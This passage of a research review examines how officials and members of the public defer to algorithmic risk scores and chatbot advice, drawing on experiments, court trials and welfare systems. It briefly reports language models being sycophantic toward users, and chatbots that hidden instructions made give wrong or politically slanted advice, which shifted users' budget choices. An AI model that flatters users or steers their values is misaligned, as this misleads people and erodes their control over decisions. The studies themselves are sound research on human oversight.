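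Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 participants in the earlier study who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, they estimated that the earlier participants followed wrong AI advice 18 percent of the time and the cadets 8 percent. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The paper's simpler figures, 9.0 and 3.9 percent, are about half as large, apparently because they also count rounds with correct AI advice.

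Cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and in 4.6 percent with one still in testing, whereas the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Military education may explain the cadets' better judgement, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the cadets took the test three years after the public did, and the experiment did not vary their training. The cadets were also students, who may behave differently from officers with years of service.

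The paper also classifies about 45 percent of rounds in both groups as rejections of correct advice, and concludes that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. This figure seems too high. If the AI was right in half the rounds, people would have rejected nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. The count seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. There would have been many of them, since cadets had identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly during practice.

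### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Other experiments provide better evidence that people reject good advice from machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to tie their earnings to the future forecasts of a statistical algorithm or of a person. According to the abstract, those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

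Companies seem to behave similarly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors. The firms may have differed in other ways, so the survey can't show that algorithms were why they made fewer errors.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In six experiments, members of the public gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured this by how far people moved towards the advice. For example, if an official expects 100 families to need emergency housing, an adviser suggests 200, and the official settles on 130, she has moved 30 percent of the way. Participants generally moved less than they should have with both kinds of adviser.

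These results are compatible because the participants faced different situations. In the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, those who turned against the algorithm had seen it make mistakes and were choosing whose future forecasts to depend on. In the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people could move part of the way towards the advice, and they valued it without seeing how the algorithm worked. People give up less by adjusting an estimate than by handing over the whole task. Horowitz and Kahn add that people follow advice more readily if they are bad at the task themselves or believe the adviser has been thoroughly tested.

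Whether officials avoid or accept a system may therefore depend on which of its mistakes they see. A welfare official learns about a wrongful refusal if the claimant appeals, but may never hear about the claimants who gave up. She could keep trusting a system that makes many hidden mistakes and lose trust in a better one after a single embarrassing case in the newspapers. The Dutch civil servants' response after the benefits scandal fits this pattern, although they were judging a different algorithm from the one that caused the scandal.

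Both lines of research compare a machine with a human adviser, so neither establishes how much advice influences decisions. People who prefer a human expert to an algorithm may still follow the algorithm when it is their only adviser, and most offices that buy such a system do not also provide a human expert.

### How an office differs from an experiment

Real systems are usually right, while most of these experiments focused on wrong or disputed advice. The aircraft advice was wrong about half the time, and each participant in the Dutch studies made one decision, in which the score conflicted with the other evidence. An official whose system is wrong in one file out of 20 has much less reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy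 varied. The students in the flight simulator faced the most realistic conditions in this respect, since their aid worked in 88 events out of 100, and they made the most commission errors.

Most of the researchers also showed participants the contrary evidence. In the Dutch studies, it was in the same table as the score. A caseworker may have to open three attachments or telephone an employer to find such evidence, and she will do so only if she suspects that something is wrong. The Dutch studies showed that people can give a written evaluation more weight than a number, but nobody tested whether the participants would have looked for the evaluation themselves.

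The tasks were also short. Participants judged three teachers, 12 pairs of applicants or ten aircraft, and even the flight simulator took only a little over an hour. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect that deference could grow as civil servants gain experience with systems that perform well. An official who has confirmed 4,000 correct recommendations might treat the next one very differently from a volunteer seeing one for the first time.

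A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti covers how a system's design affects deference. As Kahn and colleagues summarise it, people rely less on wrong output when they have to engage with it critically and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Most of the experiments above used only a score or a one-line recommendation, so they don't show how officials respond to a chatbot that argues for its answer.

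The stakes in these experiments were low. The professionals in the Commission's experiment earned about five euros on average, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course. The decisions about dismissing teachers and shooting down aircraft were hypothetical. Higher stakes could make officials check the advice more carefully, but they could also make it more attractive to have a machine to blame.

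Nobody's career was at risk either, which is probably the most important difference for a ban on AI decision-making. Participants could ignore the advice without having to explain themselves to a manager or falling behind on a target. The Bureau of Reclamation's staff in *Bennett v. Spear* did not have that freedom. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed some of their participants, who were professionals, and they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and did not want to challenge its guidelines. People who ignore a score in an anonymous survey might follow the same score every day if their employer expected them to.

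## Experiments on advice from language models

An official who consults a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gets more than a score or a one-line recommendation. The model can explain why a claim should fail, answer her objections and write the refusal letter.

### What reasons, dialogue and drafts could change

An official can check the reasons a chatbot gives for its advice. If it recommends refusing a claim because the household has $9,000 in savings, she can look for the savings in the file. With only a score of 4 out of 10, she wouldn't know what to check. But reasons can also persuade people who never check them, and a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Reasons will probably help officials catch mistakes when checking is quick, but make them defer more to both good and bad advice when checking is slow.

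Deference is also harder to recognise when advice comes with reasons. An official who follows a bare score has usually adopted it because it was given. If she reads an argument, thinks it over and changes her mind, she has been persuaded, which isn't deference in the same sense. This distinction matters to someone who wants officials to think for themselves, but less to someone who wants people to keep effective authority, because in both cases a different output could have led to a different decision.

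An official talking with a chatbot can raise the objection that might have led her to override its advice. The reply may correct her mistake or talk her out of a view that was right. The chatbot may also give in and offer better arguments for her own opinion, since language models tend to agree with or flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy.

Rejecting a draft takes more work than rejecting a score. An official who rejects a score does little extra work, since she had to write the decision anyway, but if she rejects a finished letter she has to write another. The draft works rather like a default, and busy officials are probably the most likely to accept it.

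The experiments below test these predictions only roughly. None compared people given an answer with reasons to people given the same answer without them, or compared a draft with a bare recommendation. The results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to chatbots overall than of which feature causes the response.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say 10.

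In the first of three experiments, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. Those with access could ask it anything or ignore it.

In a study by Shaw and Nave, participants consulted an AI system on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own.

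The 80 percent figure makes the chatbot look more influential than it was, because people often reach the same wrong answers without help. Participants who worked alone got 54 percent of the puzzles wrong, while those with wrong advice available got about 68 percent wrong. For every 100 puzzles with wrong advice available, participants consulted the chatbot and accepted its wrong answer about 42 times, but they gave only about 14 more wrong answers than participants who worked alone. Many of those who "surrendered" would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

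The chatbot also helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. When the two kinds of puzzle are weighted equally, so that the chatbot's advice is wrong half the time, participants who had it got about 51 percent right, compared with 46 percent for those who worked alone.

In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people do without one. Participants in that experiment who had only 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 75 percent among those without a limit. When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, however, they found that people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one about 6 percent of the time, compared with roughly 18 percent for people without time pressure.

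In the third experiment, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice, compared with 20 percent in the control group. This suggests that people can check a chatbot's answer when they have a reason to. But these participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice, and officials rarely find out right away when they are wrong.

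Trials with doctors are closer to professional work than puzzles are. In a trial in late 2023, described in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared doctors who had a language model and their usual reference sources with doctors who had only the usual sources. HCPLive reported that access to the model did not make the doctors' diagnoses more accurate. Possible explanations include that the doctors ignored good advice, or that good and bad advice cancelled out.

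Qazi and colleagues designed a trial in 2025 to compare doctors who saw erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors who saw error-free ones (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had training in AI and could choose whether to use it. The model was ChatGPT-4o, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. The design can measure how much the errors harm doctors' diagnostic reasoning, but not whether doctors would do better with no advice, because both groups received some.

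Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, made both comparisons in a setting much closer to a government office. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance programme. Thirty-one worked alone, and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance and varied the share that were correct from 53 to 100 percent.

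The table shows the share of correct answers in this study and in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The figures for caseworkers cover the 35 questions that some of them saw with a wrong suggestion. These questions were harder than average.

| Study | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, puzzles | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Gosciak and colleagues, benefits questions | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

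The gap between the last two columns is one measure of the recommendation's effect. Changing the suggestion from right to wrong lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 54 percentage points among the caseworkers and 40 among Shaw and Nave's participants, who had to open the chatbot before it could influence them.

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. At least three-quarters of the caseworkers without advice had answered these questions correctly. The caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions evidently knew enough, at least as a group, to reject them, but most didn't, which is a fairly pure case of automation bias.

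The same group also rejected a lot of good advice. When 96 to 100 percent of the suggestions were right, caseworkers answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 49 percent when they worked alone. They would have scored at least 96 percent by following every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored 65 percent even when every suggestion was right.

The caseworkers seem to have been generally willing to follow the chatbot and bad at telling when they should, which probably explains both of these mistakes. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and they reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad.

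### Changing a value judgement

Many official decisions have no single correct answer. A minister who divides money between schools and police can get facts wrong, but the choice also depends on her priorities. If a chatbot changes those priorities, neither "justified reliance" nor "automation bias" describes the change, because both terms apply only when some decisions are more accurate than others.

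*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Participants played a mayor who had to divide money between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They submitted a first budget, received comments from a chatbot, exchanged at least three messages with it, and then submitted a final budget. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, with hidden instructions that made it liberal for some participants and conservative for others. A third group got a neutral version.

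Democrats who talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked with the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. They also cut the share for veterans' services by 1.8 points, but that change could be due to chance.

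In a second task, participants discussed little-known political topics, such as a type of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and the results were more mixed. The conservative chatbot didn't increase Republicans' support for conservative proposals more than the neutral one did, perhaps because they already supported them. The liberal chatbot didn't increase either party's support for liberal proposals more than the neutral one did. Fisher and colleagues noticed that the neutral chatbot had also moved both parties in a liberal direction on those proposals. A government that asks its vendor for a neutral model may therefore get one that still influences its officials' views.

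Participants who recognised that their chatbot was biased were no less affected by the bias. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but the researchers didn't assign that knowledge at random, so the knowledge may not be the cause.

The budget task is also the best test of dialogue among these experiments. Nearly half of the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on how to divide the money. In the other task, only about 6 percent asked for its opinion, and most wanted to know what the topic was. People may use the same system to look up information when they are learning about an issue and to get advice when they have to make a decision.

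These results don't show that the chatbot made the decision. Five or six points is a modest change, and some participants may have heard a good argument they hadn't considered. They were also only playing the role of mayor, without voters or a party to answer to. But five points of a real city's budget is a lot of money, and if every department consulted the same model, the shifts would all go in the same direction.

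### Becoming more confident

A chatbot can make an official more confident in a decision without changing it. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those who worked alone. The chatbot group's accuracy was only about five points higher. Within that group, participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

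When participants in the third experiment rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were still more often right about the answers they felt surer of. An official could therefore use her doubts to decide which files to check, but she would have fewer doubts than she should.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites similar research by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots came to think more highly of their own ability without a matching improvement in skill. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer, even when the advice is wrong and they are paid to be accurate. This might matter more in a government office than in a laboratory, because an official who feels sure will probably close a claimant's file instead of asking for another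 document.

### Would stronger models help?

The chatbots in these experiments ran on models now several generations old, and the caseworkers' suggestions didn't depend on a live model. A stronger model would give wrong advice less often, so it should increase justified reliance. If people responded as they did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, they would be correct about 69 percent of the time with a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent with the one that was wrong half the time.

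The effect of a more accurate model on automation bias can be measured by the share of its mistakes that officials accept or by the number that get through. Suppose a model is wrong in 200 of 1,000 files and an official accepts 70 percent of its mistakes, so 140 get through. A better model is wrong in only 50 files. If she trusts it more and accepts 90 percent of its mistakes, 45 get through. She catches a smaller share of the errors, but claimants are much better off because fewer errors affect them.

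The number of accepted mistakes could rise only if her acceptance rate more than quadrupled, which is impossible from 70 percent. Stronger models should therefore increase justified reliance and reduce the total number of mistakes, though people may also accept a larger share of the wrong advice. The remaining errors could be harder to spot, because a model that reasons better can probably also defend a wrong answer better.

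It is less clear that people's trust would rise with accuracy. The caseworkers did not follow the better chatbots significantly more often, so they missed some of the benefit of the improvement. But they saw only 45 questions and got no feedback, so they had little chance to build trust.

This reasoning does not apply to value judgements. If a stronger model argues more persuasively for spending money on schools, more officials may adopt its priorities, with no gain in accuracy to offset the loss of control.

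### Evidence from real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what people ask for on their own, whereas laboratory participants answer questions that researchers have chosen. The team, several of whom work for Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe", so that no researcher had to read private messages.

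Anthropic measured the risk that users hand over moral judgements to Claude. It rated about 1 in 2,100 conversations as severe, meaning that the user systematically left questions of right and wrong to Claude, and about 1 in 210 as moderate. A second measure covers users who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their values, for instance by asking what to write to a partner and sending the text unchanged. Severe cases were rarer on this measure, at about 1 in 6,000, but moderate ones were more common, at about 1 in 113.

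The rates varied a lot by subject. Including distorted beliefs, about 3 percent of conversations on legal and government matters carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with 8 or 9 percent of those on relationships and lifestyle and less than 1 percent of those on software. Many of the people asking about law and government were presumably private citizens with a legal problem, so the 3 percent figure is weak evidence about officials.

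Users rated the riskier conversations more positively than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's judgement or sent what it wrote and then regretted it. This suggests that officials may not notice when they rely on a chatbot too much, because they may be pleased with it at the time.

In a separate project, Anthropic let outside researchers study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. A team at Stanford University found that in over half of the conversations people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters the user set the direction, and users generally adapted Claude's output instead of copying it. The prediction that people will accept a finished draft as it stands therefore seems too simple, though users can change a draft's wording without changing the decision it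 contains.

Conversation logs have limits that more data would not remove. They don't show what the user would have decided without the chatbot, so researchers cannot use them to measure the effect of a recommendation. They also usually end before the user acts. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a user adopting a value judgement that wasn't really their own, but they point out that a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. They also stress that deference isn't harmful in itself, and a log seldom shows whether the user had good reason to trust the answer.

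The ratings are uncertain too. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one step of a human's, but the scale has only four steps, and by this measure "mild" and "moderate" count as a match. The data also come only from consumer accounts, so they exclude a ministry that runs Claude under its own contract. They might include an official who secretly pastes a claimant's file into a personal account, but nobody could tell that the user was an official.

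### What is known about officials

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment covered here on people who exercise public power. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches Pakistani statutes and rulings and cites what it finds. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One received JudgeGPT and training in using it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course.

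Access alone did not make judges dependent on the tool. Judges who took only the general course submitted an average of about 25 prompts each, compared with about 212 for those with specific training. Judges mainly used the tool for legal research and help with writing. The specific training, which included a warning about invented citations, led them to use it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to catch.

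Courts with more of the specially trained judges resolved more cases. In a district where about 20 percent of judges had been assigned to that group, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. The share of decisions appealed did not rise. Mehmood and colleagues also found little evidence that judgments became harder to read or more biased in their language about women or religion.

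These results are encouraging about productivity, but they don't show how much judges deferred to JudgeGPT. The researchers did not deliberately give anyone wrong advice or compare how judges with and without JudgeGPT decided the same case. Appeals are a weak substitute for these tests, because a litigant who can't afford to appeal may accept a bad judgment, and it was too early to know how many appeals would succeed. Also, 55 percent of the judges without JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so the comparison groups weren't free of AI.

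The judges also don't hold executive authority. The Los Angeles caseworkers did receive wrong advice, but they advise applicants and don't decide their claims. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA* reports that civil servants already use AI to review evidence and make decisions, and it calls for more research on how this affects their behaviour. Until more research is done, the best guess is that officials resemble the caseworkers, who accepted wrong answers they could have caught and rejected right ones they needed. Officials could do better than the caseworkers if they know their own rules better, or worse if they feel more pressure to agree.

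*An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (Rønning, 2026), registered in November, would come closer to a senior official's situation. Participants with leadership responsibility answer three cases, and some then see AI advice and may revise their answers. But the advice is fixed in advance, so participants can't argue with the AI or ask it to write the decision for them.

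## Courts, welfare offices and police: evidence from systems in use

Officials were taking automated advice long before chatbots existed, usually as a score calculated from a short checklist. The best evidence comes from American criminal courts. Judges do not hold executive power, but like many officials they decide one case at a time, often in minutes, and are free to reject the recommendation they receive. Some courts have let researchers withhold the recommendation at random, so that decisions made with and without it can be compared. Others have changed their rules in ways that allow a similar comparison.

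### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay to leave jail. Defendants who can't raise the money may stay there until their case is over. House Bill 463, a state law that took effect on 8 June 2011, recommended that judges not require money from anyone whom a risk algorithm rated low or moderate risk.

Kentucky was already using the algorithm, which gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, mostly for criminal history. Anyone with fewer than 14 points counted as low or moderate risk. A court employee could tell the judge the rating over the phone, and the judge decided within a few minutes. The new law kept this calculation and added a recommendation. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a brief one such as "flight risk" was enough.

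In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants, so their cases indicate what would have happened without it. Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges had waived money bail for 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half.

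Some of that increase may have occurred because the law also obliged judges to consider the ratings, which some had probably ignored before. Albright therefore compared defendants just below and just above the 14-point line. After the law, judges waived bail 12.7 percentage points more often for those just below it. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because defendants just below the line had a better rating and fewer earlier felony convictions.

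The remaining 6.2 points are a large effect because judges waived bail for only 16 percent of defendants just above the line. After adjusting for judges who ignored the ratings, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone made judges 30 to 40 percent more likely to waive bail in these borderline cases.

Yet the median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time, waiving money bail for only 37 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants (American Constitution Society, 2018). An inspector who saw only that override rate would probably conclude that judges were ignoring the recommendation.

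The override rate was high because the legislature's rule recommended waiving bail far more often than judges had been doing. About 90 percent of defendants qualified for the recommendation, but judges had been waiving bail for only 32 percent. Albright calculated that a cutoff of 4 points would have matched the existing rate. Judges might then have accepted most of the recommendations, but bail decisions would have changed very little.

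The law had much less effect on who left jail. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who were released rose only from 63 to 67 percent, according to the American Constitution Society. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that even the change in bail decisions faded as judges returned to their old habits.

### Trials in Wisconsin and Utah

Kentucky's recommendation came from a statute, so judges may have been deferring to the legislature more than to the algorithm. Two randomised trials come closer to testing the effect of the advice alone. Both used the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new offence. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

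In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners saw the PSA risk assessment in a randomly chosen half of first hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners' decisions shifted modestly towards the assessment's recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new offence, commissioners released 58 percent without payment when they had no assessment and 45 percent when they had one. Most of the difference was extra bail orders of $500 or less.

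*Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the same trial. Decisions went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Showing the recommendation raised the agreement rate by only about 5.6 percentage points, so most of the agreement would have occurred even if nobody had seen it.

A more recent trial covered 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges there decided from paper files, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. One might expect them to rely more on a recommendation, since they had so little other information. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, published counts that make it possible to work out how often judges released people without cash bail:

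| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without cash bail | 20% released | 28% released |
| Other outcome | 15% released | 16% released |

When the system recommended release, seeing the recommendation raised judges' release rate by about eight percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Judges still required cash bail or detention in 72 percent of those cases. When the system did not recommend release, seeing its output made almost no difference.

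The recommendations were generally harsher than the commissioners' decisions in Wisconsin and more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both places, decisions moved towards the recommendations, but most disagreements remained. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly found that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that judges often override them.

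These tools are simple by current standards, and most use conventional statistics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review in which six pretrial tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on a common measure of accuracy. A score of 0.7 means that, given one person who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tool rates the first as riskier 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Judges who resist a tool like this might defer much more to a system that was nearly always right.

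### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for certain drug, theft and fraud offenders in July 2002. The legislature wanted to keep a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and the sentencing commission set the cut-off to select the quarter with the lowest risk. If an offender scored below the cut-off, the judge's worksheet had a tick in a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". Alternative punishment meant probation or, for people facing prison, possibly a shorter term in a local jail.

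*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off, who had the tick, with those just above it, who did not. The two groups were otherwise very similar. Those with the tick were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

This comes close to measuring the recommendation's effect, which was far smaller than the 54 points among the Los Angeles caseworkers. But the caseworkers were answering factual questions, while Virginia's judges were choosing a punishment. Prosecutors and defence lawyers had also often negotiated the sentence before the judge saw the worksheet.

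Judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for alternative punishment. They could ignore a recommendation without giving a reason. Judges normally had to justify departures from the sentencing guidelines in writing, but for these offenders both the usual sentence and the alternative complied with the guidelines.

Overall, the score did not change how many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. One would expect the opposite if officials defer more the longer they work with a system, although a tool that nobody found useful is a poor test of that idea.

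### Who gets the blame

Kentucky's judges changed their decisions even though the algorithm gave them no new information. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for them. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who commits another crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release allows the judge to share the blame with whoever wrote it.

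Albright tested this on defendants with minor charges and no risk factors. Judges already knew that these people were low risk, so the rating added almost no information, but the law still raised the share who got bail without payment by about 15 percentage points. That result fits the explanation based on blame, but it would also fit judges who thought they should respect the legislature's wishes.

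Something similar may have happened in Virginia after it introduced a risk score for sex offenders. The score could only raise the maximum sentence that the guidelines recommended, yet these offenders' sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected lenient judges politically. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone unnecessarily.

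The desire for protection can also make officials harsher. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The rates at which defendants missed court or offended changed little. The judges probably hadn't learned anything new about the algorithm's accuracy in the weeks before the election, so they most likely followed it more often because overriding it had become riskier for them.

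US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers, who are executive officials, a risk assessment tool for deciding whether to detain people. Until June 2017, the tool could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy* explains that ICE then removed release as a possible recommendation and made the tool refer cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. The tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

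According to research by Hausman that Albright cites, release rates then fell by 50 percent, even though officers could still release people. Albright warns that the effect of the recommendation can't be isolated, because the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time. The officers also knew what their agency wanted, and they lack the independence of judges. That makes the case more relevant to a ban on AI decision-making, because most executive officials have superiors too. The case also shows how an agency can change policy by editing software while its officers still sign the decisions.

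### Whom officials overrode, and whether they were right

Virginia's judges were especially likely to reject the algorithm's advice about young people. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that introducing the score made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones, and that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

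The judges who overrode the recommendations may have agreed that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still thought that prison was the wrong punishment, so those overrides should not be counted as failures of prediction. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe these departures as systematic and suggestive of other objectives. A rule that reserves decisions for people exists partly to let them apply values that a score leaves out.

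Discretion also lets officials treat people unequally. Among the Virginia judges whom the score influenced most, racial disparities increased after its introduction. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and these judges also treated high-scoring white defendants more leniently than black defendants with the same scores. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in release, although the state had intended it as a reform.

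In Dane County, the commissioners seem to have been right to resist the recommendations. Ben-Michael and colleagues defined a mistake as requiring bail from someone who would not have offended if released, or releasing someone who then offended. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly reduce the commissioners' mistakes, and following it every time would have led to more unnecessary bail orders. The recommendations were clearly worse than the commissioners' decisions if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who offends, and they were not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

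Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, also did worse than the commissioners. But the analysis found no sign that the commissioners were generally good at choosing which of the algorithm's recommendations to override.

Better bail decisions might not have prevented much crime. Danser and colleagues estimated that the commissioner's bail decision affected the behaviour of only about 5 percent of defendants. Twenty-eight percent of defendants in the group with assessments committed a new offence, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

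Some people seem to be much better at overriding algorithms than others. In another American bail system, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of them did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness, and they seem to have made more use of relevant information that it lacked. Telling every judge to override more often would therefore have made decisions worse on average.

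Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, noticed many of their scoring algorithm's mistakes. Since 2016 the county has used the algorithm to score reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and the staff who take the calls decide whether to investigate. The highest scores lead to an investigation by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override this.

For a time, a technical fault caused the screen to display wrong scores for some families. Researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared how staff responded to right and wrong ones. Staff were less likely to follow the displayed score when it was wrong, even when disagreeing required a supervisor's approval. They were clearly not just copying the score, though they missed some errors.

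Unlike most participants in laboratory experiments, the call-takers had evidence of their own to compare with the score, because they had spoken to the person making the report and could look up the family's records. The fault also produced errors that people can notice, such as a low score for a family with a long and worrying history. The call-takers would have found it harder to catch a model that misjudged a family for subtler reasons.

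### Offices where hardly anyone disagrees

In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked the person a series of questions and entered the answers, and the computer assigned a profile. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases.

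The Polish government meant its profiling system to be advisory, but clerks left the computer's profile unchanged for more than 99 people in 100. They had little time for each person. Some feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed a profile, and others thought the computer was more objective than they were. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis in 2018, and the government abolished the system in 2019. The Austrian employment service was developing its own system at the time.

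Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again. The estimate affects how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's rating in about 95 percent of cases. The rules partly explain this, because they let officers raise the rating but not lower it, so an officer who thought the rating was too high had to keep it.

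That restriction may well be sensible, since a woman can be killed if police underestimate the danger. But it means the 95 percent figure includes both officers who agreed with the rating and officers who could not lower it. In 2025 Spain replaced the system with a new version and dropped the lowest rating, which had meant no appreciable risk, so the old override rate is a poor guide to the new version.

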